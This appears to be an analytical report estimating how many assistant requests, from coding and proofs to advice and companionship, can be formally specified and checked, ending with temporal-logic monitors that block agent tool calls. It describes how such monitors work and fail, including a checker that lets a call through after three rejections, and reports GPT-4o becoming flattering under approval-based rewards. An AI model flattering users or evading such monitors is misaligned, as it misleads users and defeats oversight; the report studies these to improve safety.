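In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. This can happen when a test checks for something that wasn't in the request. For example, if a user asks for a form that refuses negative ages, a test might require the exact words "Age must be positive" and reject a program that refuses them with a different message.

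OpenAI chose the 138 problems because models often failed to solve them. They make up 27.6 percent of the benchmark. Models sometimes fail because a test rejects correct solutions, so the 59.4 percent rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Models usually pass those, so fewer of their tests should reject correct solutions, but many could accept wrong ones, which would make the problems look easier.

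In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. This estimate covers the whole benchmark, so it is more comparable to the 16.4 percent than to the 59.4 percent. Each SWE-bench Pro task includes written requirements describing the behaviour that the tests check, and some also list the function names to use. If tasks with this much detail can still be broken, a test written quickly from a one-line prompt is even less likely to match what the user meant.

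Together, the review and the first audit show that at most 418 of the original 1,699 real software tasks, about a quarter, came with a usable specification, meaning a clear description and sound tests. More tasks could be given one, since a developer can often repair a bad test by removing requirements the user never asked for.

### Calculation, tutoring and proof

Everyday calculations are among the easiest requests to check. A program can recompute an 18 percent tip, substitute a solution back into its equation, or differentiate an integral and compare the result with the original function. Mistakes are more likely in setting up the problem. The answer to "How much paint do I need for this room?" depends on the number of coats, the area of the windows and how much wall a litre covers. Once the user has supplied these, the answer can be calculated, but a program that checks only the arithmetic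 would miss an error such as leaving out the second coat. A few requests that look like calculations also need judgement, such as dividing a bill fairly between people who ordered different things.

Tutoring is different because the student usually wants to understand. Suppose a student writes:

2(x + 3) = 10
2x + 3 = 10
x = 3.5

A program can locate the error by solving each line. The first gives x = 2 and the second gives x = 3.5, so the mistake is in the step between them. If the student asked only which step was wrong, the request is test-checkable. If the student asked for help understanding why, someone has to judge whether the explanation suits that student, because even an accurate explanation can be useless to a twelve-year-old.

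Formal checking is most useful in research mathematics, where proofs are long and few people are qualified to check them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like Rocq. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. When a Lean proof passes, readers don't have to check the argument step by step or trust the model that wrote it. OpenAI warns that results nobody has formalised could contain errors, so mathematicians have to check those arguments themselves.

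Lean proves the formal statement, which may not be the claim in the manuscript's English text. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. With N and p standing for whole numbers from zero upwards, a correct version and a slightly wrong one are:

A correct specification of the twin prime conjecture is "for every N there is a p such that p > N, and both p and p + 2 are prime." It would be wrong to write "for every N there is a p such that, if p > N, then both p and p + 2 are prime."

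The wrong version can be proven in one line by choosing p = 0. Zero is never greater than N, so the condition after "if" is false and the statement is true for every N. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless author could then claim to have proven the conjecture.

Definitions can introduce the same kind of error. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, because they can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0 by convention, so a formula copied from a paper can change its meaning. People still have to check that the statement and its definitions match the intended theorem, though the statement and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. Lean also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting.

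A request to prove a stated theorem is proof-checkable even if nobody can find the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. A request for an interesting generalisation of the theorem has no formal condition for success, although Lean could check a proof of any generalisation that someone proposes.

### Specification rates for technical work

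Nobody has measured the specification rate, the fraction of requests that can be given a checkable specification, for any of these kinds of request, so the ranges below are judgements. They are rates for the narrow share, which excludes reference-checkable requests, and they assume the user can answer questions while someone writes the condition.

| Kind of request | Specification rate | What limits it |
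|---|---|---|
| Managing versions of code with Git | 70–90% | Useful commit messages, and clashes between two people's edits |
| Fixing bugs | 60–85% | Visual faults and disputed behaviour |
| Creating new code | 35–65% | Appearance and ease of use |
| Restructuring code, writing tests, connecting systems | 25–55% | Whether code is easier to read |
| Explaining code | 5–15% | Whether the explanation helps |
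| Analysing data | 30–60% | What to compare, and how to summarise it |
| Everyday calculation | 85–95% | Missing facts and questions of fairness |
| Mathematics tutoring | 15–40% | Whether the student understands |
| Proving a stated theorem | 80–95% | Concepts that nobody has defined formally |

The range for bug fixes relies most on outside evidence. Models fixed about 85 percent as many benchmark bugs when they weren't told the intended behaviour as when they were, so it is often clear from the code. But the benchmark contains only bugs that somebody could write a test for, and real bug reports also include misaligned buttons and awkward wording. If a quarter of reports are like these and 80 percent of the rest can be specified, the rate is 60 percent, the bottom of the range.

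New code has a lower range because developers often ask for whole interfaces. The experts specified all 164 functions in HumanEval, which suggests that nearly every small, self-contained function can be specified. A booking page contains many such functions, but its user also wants it to look good. Restructuring has a still lower range because a reader has to judge whether the code has become clearer. The group that includes restructuring isn't at the bottom because a program can test whether two systems exchange data, and can insert faults in code to see whether new tests catch them.

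Most explanations have to be graded by judgment, but some questions about code have exact answers. For example, a program can list every function that calls a given one. The answer to a question about a public library may also be in its documentation. The broad share could therefore include around 15 to 35 percent of explanations.

The tutoring range reflects how much students' requests vary. Many students want only the answer to an exercise or confirmation that their own answer is right, and a program can usually check both. The number of such requests is unknown because OpenAI's tutoring category combines mathematics with other subjects and answers with explanations.

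Applying these ranges to the mix of requests in *SWE-chat* gives a rate for programming with agents as a whole:

| Kind of request | Share of classifiable prompts | Contribution at the low rate | Contribution at the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining code | 26.6% | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Managing versions with Git | 18.4% | 12.9 | 16.6 |
| Creating new code | 17.7% | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Fixing bugs | 17.7% | 10.6 | 15.0 |
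| Restructuring, tests, connections | 19.7% | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Total | 100% | 36% | 58% |

The total leaves out the 31.5 percent of prompts that the classifier labelled "other". If none of those can be specified, the range falls to 25 to 40 percent. That range is probably too low, because the classifier saw each prompt without its context. For example, "try again" after a failed bug fix repeats a request that may have a good test, but the prompt doesn't look like a task on its own.

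The share of programming requests in chat that can be specified is probably lower, around 25 to 45 percent. On ChatGPT, about half of technical messages at work ask for information or advice, and the rate for explanations applies to most of these. The other half ask for an output, usually new code or a repair. If new code and repairs are equally common, 48 to 75 percent of that half can be specified, and averaging this with the rate for explanations gives 26 to 45 percent.

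## Checking writing, information, advice and companionship

Outside programming and mathematics, few requests have results that a program can fully check. Factual questions are the largest exception, and they count towards the broad share because someone can compare the answer with a source. Most writing and advice needs a grader who interprets criteria, and personal conversation usually has no standard beyond the user's response.

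### Format limits in writing requests

Writing requests often include constraints, and some of these are exact. *IFDECORATOR* (2025), a paper on a method for training models to follow instructions, calls a constraint hard if a script can check it ("exactly 100 words") and soft if someone has to judge it (an emotional tone).

Many requests mix the two. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from real chat logs in which a user wants a poem about a puppy who is nervous about being adopted but ends up loving his family. The poem must be 16 lines long, mention the puppy's black spots and include at least two lines of dialogue from the family. A program can count the lines once somebody has decided whether the title counts. It can search for "black spots", but it would then reject a poem about "dark patches". It can find quotation marks but can't reliably tell who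 is speaking. Even a poem that meets all three constraints can be bad.

Research on machine-checkable instructions mostly follows IFEval, a 2023 benchmark. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes it as 541 synthetic prompts, each with one to three constraints from a list of 25 types, such as word counts and required keywords. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of such constraints. Its benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new types. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns. The best of the 14 models tested met every constraint in only 48.4 percent of conversations, so constraints that are easy to check can still be hard to meet.

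None of these benchmarks shows how often real constraints are checkable, because their designers chose constraints that code can check. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 constraints in about 5,000 training prompts of this kind. Required phrases make up 31 percent, paragraph counts 22 percent and prescribed opening words 18 percent. Another 4.5 percent prescribe how a particular paragraph must begin, which few people care about when writing an everyday letter.

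Lior and colleagues instead used real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They removed coding requests and kept the 10% that a language model scored as most likely to contain constraints, which left 7,523 tasks with an average of 3.25 constraints each. The most common types concern what to include or avoid and what to emphasise. The study used a language model to judge every constraint, so it doesn't report how many a program could have checked. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) presents an earlier collection of real requests, which average 3.5 constraints each, and describes rule-based checking as infeasible.

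Lior and colleagues gave their classifier instructions containing 40 sample constraints, five for each of eight types. A program could conclusively check about eight of them: all five on length, plus a numbered list, a banned brand name and a limit of five words per sentence. It couldn't do so for any of the samples on tone, persona, emphasis or quality. This gives only a rough idea of the share because the samples weight each type equally, which real users don't, but two other counts are similar or somewhat higher.

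| Constraints counted | Number | Share that code can check |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items for chat conversations, written by a model on the pattern of human-written ones | 10,003 | 20.4% |
| "Hard" constraints in tasks where a model develops an idea over several turns | 234 | 44.4% |

The first row comes from the second half of ComplexIF, which covers instructions such as keeping to a persona. The second comes from *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), where the checkable constraints are those with a number, such as a budget. Even checking for a forbidden word can require interpretation there, because a proposal that promises "no electronics" contains the word "electronics".

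These shares are for single constraints, while the formalizable share is for whole requests. If each constraint independently has a 20 percent chance of being checkable, a request with three constraints has a less than 1 percent chance of being fully checkable. If each has a 44 percent chance, the request's chance is about 9 percent. Checkable constraints probably cluster in certain requests, which would raise both figures. But nearly every writing request also has an unwritten condition that the text be good, so the share of requests that a program can fully check must be lower.

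Another reason to keep code and judgement apart is that language models are poor at counting words. In WildIFEval, models did worst on length, but a language model decided whether they had met the limit, so some of those failures may be the judge's errors. *VerIF* (2025) found that code was more accurate than a model at checking hard constraints, while a model was more accurate at checking soft ones.

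### Editing, translation and creative work

Some editing requests can be specified exactly. One WildIFEval user pasted a restaurant guide and asked for each restaurant's name and the first three sentences of its description, word for word, in a fixed layout. A program can check all of this against the pasted guide. It can also check requests to sort a list of references or remove double spaces. Correcting spelling is close to exact, though a program has to leave names and deliberate misspellings alone. "Make this sound more confident" isn't exact at all, and requests for better prose are surely far more common in chat than requests for verbatim extraction.

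A reader can compare each statement in a summary with the original text, which catches invented facts but doesn't determine what the summary should have included. For example, a summary of a tenancy agreement may be accurate in every line but omit the clause that lets the landlord double the rent.

Anthropic considers the answer to a translation request "largely determined by the text". A translator does have little freedom compared with a web designer, but a reader must still judge among many acceptable wordings. A company's glossary settles how to translate its product terms, and a dictionary settles single words, at least those with one common meaning.

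Grading stories, brainstorming and pictures mostly requires judgment. If a user asks for a logo 512 pixels square with a transparent background, a program can check the size and the background but not whether the logo is good. When a user asks for an analysis of an image, a person can check the answer against the image. Anyone can compare a transcribed serial number with the photograph, but checking an answer to "What is wrong with my plant?" may take a botanist.

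### Comparing claims with sources

A reference check on a long answer involves several steps. Suppose a user asks when *Middlemarch* was published, and the assistant replies: "George Eliot published *Middlemarch* in 1871. It first came out in instalments, and it is her finest novel." The checker first splits the answer into separate claims, replacing "it" with the title so that each claim makes sense alone:

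- George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*.
- *Middlemarch* was published in 1871.
- *Middlemarch* first came out in instalments.
- *Middlemarch* is George Eliot's finest novel.

The last claim is an opinion, so the checker sets it aside. For each of the others, the checker looks for a passage in a reliable source and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The instalments appeared from December 1871 to December 1872, so a strict checker would reject the date "1871", while a lenient one would accept it.

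*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites FActScore, which splits text into atomic facts and compares each with a knowledge source. But automated systems often leave the final decision to a language model. Yin gives the example of FacTool, which gathers evidence with search engines and code, then has a model judge it. Yin also argues that another model's answer can't serve as the reference, since the two models may make the same mistake. This seems right, so "reference-checkable" describes what a careful person with the source could settle, and an automatic checker may do considerably worse.

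Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a checker correctly accepts 95 percent of true claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept all the claims in an answer with 20 true claims only 36 percent of the time. Checking a random sample of claims doesn't help much. If one of 20 claims is false, someone who wants at most a 5 percent chance of missing it has to check 19 of them.

People also check answers poorly when they rely on the assistant's own explanation instead of comparing it with something else. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Si and others in which explanations from language models helped people check facts faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

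Even a flawless comparison shows only that the answer agrees with the source. A shop's website may still list last winter's opening hours, and an assistant that repeats them will pass the check even though they are out of date. Ten websites may have copied the same wrong birth date from one encyclopedia article, which looks like ten confirmations. If a leaflet doesn't mention that two medicines interact, the checker can't tell whether they are safe together or whether nobody has studied the combination. A specification for a factual question should therefore name the source and the date. Users almost never include these, but somebody could usually add them without asking for the users' opinion.

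Product searches divide the same way. The answer to "Find the cheapest 65-watt charger in stock at these three shops" is on the shops' pages. "Which charger should I buy?" depends on what the user cares about, and even after the user explains, a reader has to weigh price against durability.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Many questions ask for everything of some kind, and for these a correct answer can still be incomplete. Yin separates the two properties. Let C be the set of items in an answer, and let P(x) mean that x has the property the user asked about:

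Correctness: for every c in C, P(c) holds.

Completeness: for every x, if P(x) holds, then x is in C.

In one of Yin's tests, a model answered a = 2 to a problem with two solutions, 0 and 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirmed that it was a solution but could not reveal the missing 0, because nobody had proposed it. The error appeared only when a symbolic solver computed all the solutions and compared them with the answer. Testing more candidates can catch more errors of this type but can't show that none remain.

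This test illustrates Yin's claim that completeness is possible only for formally specifiable properties, meaning those someone can encode in a system that always reaches a decision. By contrast, checking every mushroom against a list of poisonous British species can't rule out a poisonous species that no one has tested.

Some facts about the world seem to be counterexamples. For instance, anyone can confirm that a list of European Union members is complete. Yin's argument allows for this, since a check may be complete within a part of the world that somebody has formalised. But this allowance brings the argument close to a definition, because any property whose completeness someone can check then counts as formalised to that extent. Yin calls the central claim "definitional".

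In practice, whether a question has a complete answer depends on whether an institution has set the full list of correct items. Governments have done this for members of parliament and the documents needed for a passport application, but nobody has for the side effects of a new drug or the causes of the First World War. Everyday questions therefore have complete answers more often than the phrase "open-world" suggests, though these answers are complete only relative to a list that may be out of date.

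Yin's wider ranking of checks has weaker evidence behind it. When several language models applied it independently, their results agreed well with each other (κ of 0.77 to 0.84), but a model's results agreed only moderately with Yin's (0.43 to 0.55). No other person has applied the ranking to a shared set of cases.

### Advice that turns out to be exact

Requests for advice vary more than any other kind. One WildIFEval user wanted a study plan for a student taking 16 listed courses over four semesters, four in each. Every prerequisite had to come at least one semester before the course that needs it, and some courses were available only in autumn or spring. A short program can check a plan against all of these rules, so this advice is as testable as a sorting function. The rules also fix half the plan, because the mathematics and biology courses form two prerequisite chains of four, and each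 semester must include one course from each chain.

Another user in the same collection asked for advice in the voice of a yoga coach. The student had made three mistakes in a pose, and the coach had to address all three, be professional and encouraging, and not mention any new mistakes. If the coach adds "and remember to breathe", one grader will read this as encouragement and another as pointing out a fourth mistake. The request still needs interpretation, even though it states five constraints.

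Health questions also have exact parts. Doctors use the Alvarado score, which adds up points for eight findings, to estimate how likely appendicitis is. Yin had a program calculate it from written case descriptions and return a range when information was missing. In one fictional case the range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis. In another it was 7 to 9, which meant high risk whatever the missing result was. The calculation is test-checkable, but a patient usually wants to know whether to go to hospital tonight. That decision also depends on how far away the hospital is, who is at home to help, and how much the patient fears an unnecessary trip.

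### What a rubric adds

For advice of this kind, researchers usually write a rubric. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The score is:

score = points earned / sum of all positive points

An invented example in the same format shows where interpretation is needed. A user has had a headache for three days, ibuprofen isn't helping, and they ask whether to see a doctor.

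| Criterion | Points | How a grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if a stiff neck, confusion or weakness appears | +10 | Judges whether "see someone if it gets worse" is enough |
| Asks how much ibuprofen the user has taken | +6 | Looks for the question |
| Gives the correct maximum daily dose | +5 | Compares it with the leaflet |
| Uses language a layperson can follow | +4 | Judges |
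| Has at most 200 words | +3 | Counts |
| Presents a guess as a diagnosis | −8 | Judges |

Suppose an answer meets every positive criterion except the question about ibuprofen, and includes the sentence "This is most likely a tension headache." The rubric permits reading that sentence as either a reasonable estimate or a diagnosis. A grader who reads it as an estimate gives the answer 22 of 28 points, or 79 percent, while one who reads it as a diagnosis subtracts 8 points, leaving 50 percent.

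Such disagreements are common among experts. OpenAI found that its model grader matched physicians' verdicts on *HealthBench* criteria with an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Physicians matched each other about equally well. For *GDPval* (2025), its benchmark of work from 44 occupations, OpenAI had experienced professionals compare work such as reports and presentations without knowing which came from a model. Any two professionals agreed about 71 percent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them about 66 percent of the time.

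Rubrics are still good for comparing models. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, a model's score moved by 5 to 9 points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Averaging over thousands of answers removes much of the noise in single verdicts. Averaging doesn't help with a specification, which has to accept or reject each individual answer.

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) measured how well models judge whether an answer meets a single constraint taken from a real chat. Other models had written the answers to satisfy or violate each constraint. The researchers had already dropped constraints on which three model judges often disagreed, such as "Write a creative response". The judge they chose recognised 98.8 percent of the violations but only 88.3 percent of the compliant answers. A typical ComplexIF rubric task has six items, so if the judge made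 independent mistakes at this rate, it would accept a perfect answer only about 47 percent of the time. Borderline answers would probably be harder to judge, since the violations in this test were deliberate.

Better judges would raise these numbers without making the rubric formal, because a judge would still have to interpret the words "enough" and "follow" in a criterion. The rubric may also be incomplete in Yin's sense. An answer can include all ten things a physician listed and still frighten the patient for no reason, or miss a danger the physician didn't think of. There is no procedure for showing that a list of criteria covers everything that matters to a particular patient.

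### Subjective and uncheckable requests

Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and classed about 44 percent as subjective, meaning that Claude had to do more than supply facts. It classified them this way to find conversations in which Claude might express values, such as honesty or thoroughness. The other 56 percent can't be taken as Claude's broad share, because subjective doesn't simply mean uncheckable.

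The two overlap a lot, but not completely:

| | A condition can settle it | No condition can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Seat the wedding guests so that no divorced couple shares a table | Tell me whether to forgive my brother |
| Not subjective | Give the boiling point of ethanol | Explain to a ten-year-old how vaccines work |

The seating plan involves feelings but has an exact condition, and such requests are probably rare. Requests like the vaccine explanation must be much more common, because explanations are the most common output in Claude chats, and most of them deal with facts but still have to suit the reader. Fifty-six percent is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on Claude's broad share at that time, with the true figure well below it.

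### The user's approval as a standard

User satisfaction, the obvious candidate for a standard in personal conversation, can't by definition serve as a checkable specification. The more serious problem is that what satisfies users can differ from what is good for them.

A user might write late at night that a friend has betrayed them and ask whether to end the friendship. The reply most likely to please the user is that they are right. A better reply might be to ask what happened or suggest sleeping on it, but it might get a worse rating. The user might be grateful for it a month later, or might never find out that the first reply would have led them to lose the friendship.

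OpenAI ran into this problem on a large scale. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings measured users' approval accurately enough, but approval was the wrong thing to train for.

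Counting return visits is no better, because a lonely person may come back every evening to a companion that makes it easier to avoid other people. A researcher could instead measure loneliness with a questionnaire before and after three months of use. That could show whether a product helps people on average, and companies should probably do more of it. But it wouldn't show which replies were good, so a verifier couldn't use it to check individual replies.

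Some uses classed as personal conversation do have a condition that can be checked. A program can check whether a chess move is legal, or whether an answer in twenty questions is consistent with the earlier ones. Someone discussing a breakup may also ask how long a divorce takes, and the answer can be checked against a source.

### Specification rates for non-technical use

The ranges below, like those for technical work, are judgements that assume the user can answer questions while someone writes the condition. Each kind of request has one rate for the narrow share and one for the broad share.

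| Kind of request | Narrow rate | Broad rate | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing text | 3–10% | 5–15% | Whether the new text is better |
| Letters, messages and other personal writing | 0–2% | 0–3% | Tone and fit with the reader |
| Translation | 0–2% | 5–20% | Whether the meaning survives |
| Arguments and summaries | 0–3% | 5–15% | What deserves a place |
| Professional documents and reports | 0–3% | 3–10% | Emphasis and usefulness |
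| Fiction and creative ideas | 0–2% | 0–3% | Taste |
| Specific information | 2–5% | 55–80% | Open questions and poor sources |
| Products to buy | 0–2% | 15–40% | The buyer's preferences |
| Recipes | 0–1% | 5–20% | Taste |
| Tutoring, all subjects | 4–13% | 20–40% | Whether the student understands |
| How-to advice | 0–3% | 15–35% | The user's circumstances |
| Health, fitness, beauty and self-care | 0–3% | 10–25% | The user's circumstances |
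| Creating images | 0–3% | 0–5% | Appearance |
| Other media, including spreadsheets | 10–30% | 15–40% | Appearance and purpose |
| Analysing images | 0–5% | 30–60% | Expert interpretation |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 0% | 0–2% | No standard beyond the user's response |
| Greetings and chitchat | 0% | 0% | No task |
| Games and role play | 5–20% | 5–20% | Stories have no rules to check |

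The range for specific information matters most, because the category is large and its broad rate is high. The range comes from assuming that 80 to 90 percent of these requests are for a fact rather than an opinion or a long explanation, and that an adequate source exists for 70 to 90 percent of those facts. Multiplying the two gives 56 to 81 percent. The second assumption is weaker, because it would be too high for people who mostly ask about local events or about subjects with little written about them in their language.

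The narrow rate for tutoring is based on the assumption that a quarter to a third of requests are mathematical and that tests can check 15 to 40 percent of those. The broad rate adds exercises in other subjects with textbook answers, assumed to be 20 to 40 percent of the remaining requests. How-to advice has a fairly high broad rate because answers to questions such as how to reset a router can be checked against a manual, though questions about things other than machines lower the rate.

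The rates for writing are low because they count whole requests. The broad rate for translation depends heavily on whether comparison with the original text counts as a reference check. If it does, the broad rate could be 80 percent or more, while the narrow rate would stay close to zero.

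## Safety rules for actions when the task has no specification

People can write formal safety rules for an agent even when nobody can formally specify its task. The request "plan a holiday I will enjoy" has no formal specification, because whether the agent has met it depends on the traveller's opinion. But a program can check every payment the agent tries to make against the rule "never pay more than 200 euros without approval". The formalizable share excludes this request, so it can understate how much AI use formal methods could make safer.

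### The payment rule as a formula

Rules like this depend on the order of events, so researchers usually write them in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "earlier" to ordinary logic. The payment rule becomes:

G ∀r ∀a ((pay(r, a) ∧ a > 200) → O approve(r, a))

G means "at every step", ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and O means "at this or some earlier step". The variable r is a recipient, and a is an amount in euros. At a given step, pay(r, a) means that the agent pays r the amount a, and approve(r, a) means that the user approves that payment.

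A monitor is a program that receives each tool call before it runs and allows or blocks it. Here it applies the formula to part of the holiday booking:

| Step | Event | What the monitor finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent searches for hotels in Lisbon | Not a payment | Allow |
| 2 | Agent calls pay(airline, 180) | Not above 200 euros | Allow |
| 3 | Agent calls pay(hotel, 340) | Above 200 euros, no approval in the history | Block |
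| 4 | User approves 340 euros for the hotel | Adds approve(hotel, 340) to the history | No call to decide on |
| 5 | Agent calls pay(hotel, 340) | Approval at step 4 | Allow |
| 6 | Agent calls pay(hotel, 340) again | Approval at step 4 | Allow |

The blocked payment at step 3 never takes place, so it doesn't enter the history. If the hotel had raised its price to 355 euros before step 5, the agent would have needed a new approval, because the formula ties each approval to one amount.

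Step 6 shows that the formula is too weak. The agent pays the hotel twice on one approval, which the user surely didn't intend. The remedy is to replace O approve(r, a) with a stricter condition:

Y (¬pay(r, a) S approve(r, a))

Y means "at the previous step", ¬ means "not", and S means "since". The user must have approved the payment, and the agent must not have made it since. With this condition, the monitor blocks step 6.

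The formula has to match recipients and amounts, which the simplest temporal logics can't do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, for which a general-purpose monitor, MonPoly, already exists. "Metric" means formulas can include time limits, so a rule could make an approval expire after 24 hours.

The English sentence also leaves open whether 200 euros is the limit for each payment or for the whole trip. A limit for the trip needs a running total. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that basic temporal logic can't express such arithmetic and recommends a richer logic for it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a counter to limit how much an agent sends each recipient per day. An agent that has already sent a recipient s euros that day may send v more only if s + v ≤ c, where c is the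 daily limit.

Ray also proves which rules a monitor can enforce if it must decide on each action before it happens and never interfere with a compliant agent. Every violation of such a rule has to occur at a definite step, and the monitor must be able to recognise that step from the history. The payment rule meets these conditions. A monitor can't enforce "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because a missing confirmation might still arrive and the monitor can't take back a payment already made. It could enforce a substitute, such as allowing no new payment until the last one has been confirmed.

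### What such rules cover

Many properties of an agent's actions can be stated in this form:

| Property | Example | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Delete files only in the folder "Drafts" | The file path in the call |
| Spending | Spend at most 500 euros a day | A running total and a reliable clock |
| Data flow | Send nothing from the medical folder to outside addresses | What the agent has read, and the recipient |
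| Order of steps | Confirm the customer's identity before opening an order | Earlier calls and their results |
| Origin of data | Use only account numbers that came from the user or a tool | Earlier messages and results |

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a full example of a rule about the sequence of an agent's actions. A shop's agent may look up an order only if it has already successfully called the tool that finds a customer by email address, the order exists, and the order belongs to that customer. The last two conditions depend on the shop's database as well as on the agent's earlier calls.

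*From Evidence to Action* (2026) generalises this to any consequential action. An action a counts as supported if the agent has established every requirement in a list R(a) beforehand:

Supported(a) ⇔ for every r in R(a), r is established before a

A program can check this from the tool calls and the resulting state, without a language model as judge. The paper's benchmark tested ten combinations of model and agent software. The best, a Claude 5 model running in Claude Code, got 67.2 percent of cases entirely right. Each case also required the right tools and targets, so the failures weren't all missed requirements. Still, recent models clearly can't be relied on to follow such rules unaided.

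Some rules about actions still need judgement. One of Ray's examples is "never email a body containing PII" (personal data) to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the list, but deciding what counts as personal data takes judgement. Ray tested how well language models make a similar decision, using 97 ordinary and 35 harmful instructions. With a threshold set to miss at most 10 percent of the harmful instructions, Google's Gemma-2-9B wrongly blocked 78 percent of the ordinary ones. The threshold had to be very cautious because there were so few harmful examples, so a larger sample might give a better result.

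These rules mostly don't cover harms done through words. A chatbot can tell someone with chest pain to wait until Monday, or flatter a lonely user into cutting off their family, without calling a tool. *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules in the operating system, excludes such harms by design. A monitor can treat a conversation as a sequence of events and apply a rule such as "after a sign of crisis, always give a helpline number", but recognising that sign takes interpretation.

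Permitted actions can also do harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a task where the user wants to clear their YouTube history. The agent is allowed to delete browsing history, but it could also delete entries for other sites. *OSGuard* adds a check that those entries remain. The check is exact, but someone had to anticipate the side effect to write it. No such check would help if the agent booked a permitted 150-euro hotel room in an area where the traveller felt unsafe.

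### Turning a written policy into rules

Companies already have written policies for refunds, bookings and customer data, but translating them into formal rules is error-prone. In the planning tests that Dantas and colleagues review, 96.1 percent of GPT-4o's translations were well formed, but most had the wrong meaning. For temporal logic, models wrote valid formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but the formulas had the right meaning 44.4 to 86.1 percent of the time, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. The temporal-logic range is more relevant here because GPT-4o is well behind current models and planning problems are not safety rules.

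A mistranslation can be hard to spot. The shop policy in Kamath and colleagues' study allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. Their formal version accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name. They call this translation faithful, but it doesn't require the card to exist or to belong to the customer, so it is faithful only if the refund tool checks both.

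*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to extract rules from whole policies and a program to check them. The program repaired or rejected 36.7 percent of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 13.2 percent of 53 for a shop because they couldn't work as written. One rule blocked every tool until the agent had confirmed the customer's identity, including the tools that confirm it, so no conversation could proceed. Another would have made the agent ask for approval just to look up a flight. A simple program can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools, but it can't check whether a rule expresses what the company meant.

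How a rule is interpreted can greatly change the measured violation rate. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before changes. The unmonitored agent broke this policy in 66.3 percent of its changes if each change needs its own confirmation, and in 36.8 percent if one confirmation can cover several changes.

A safety rule must also leave the task possible. *Permission Denied* (2026) applied a strict security policy, derived from US government standards, to 89 command-line tasks. Seven had no solution that complied with the policy. The other 82 did, and for 50 of those the original reference solution worked unchanged.

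### What happens when monitors enforce rules

Monitoring during a run is the only approach Dantas and colleagues find in production, and they say its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. The production system they describe, Meta's LlamaFirewall, relies partly on models that detect suspicious prompts and reasoning, so its use doesn't show that companies are enforcing formal rules. The review also leaves out companies' unpublished systems.

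Its best-known result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions but few tasks ended both safe and correct. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written rules. It ran 50 airline and 115 retail tasks three times each with every combination of two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and three agent designs, for a total of 2,970 runs. A task counts as correct if the database ends in the right state, and as safe if a separate audit program finds no violation in the run.

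The simplest of the three designs runs the model's tool calls immediately. In the other two, the same model also plans and checks each call before it runs, but only one of them includes the company's rules in the checker's prompt. The checker sends a rejected call back with a reason. After three rejections in a row, the last proposed call is executed anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

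| Model and domain | Correct, no checker | Safe and correct, no checker | Correct, checker with rules | Safe and correct, checker with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Adding a checker never lowered the rate of safe success (SSR), which was already close to zero without one, so these figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' summary that "Enforcement reduces SSR". The checker didn't raise the rate much either, and it doubled or nearly tripled the number of tokens. In nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent found no safe alternative.

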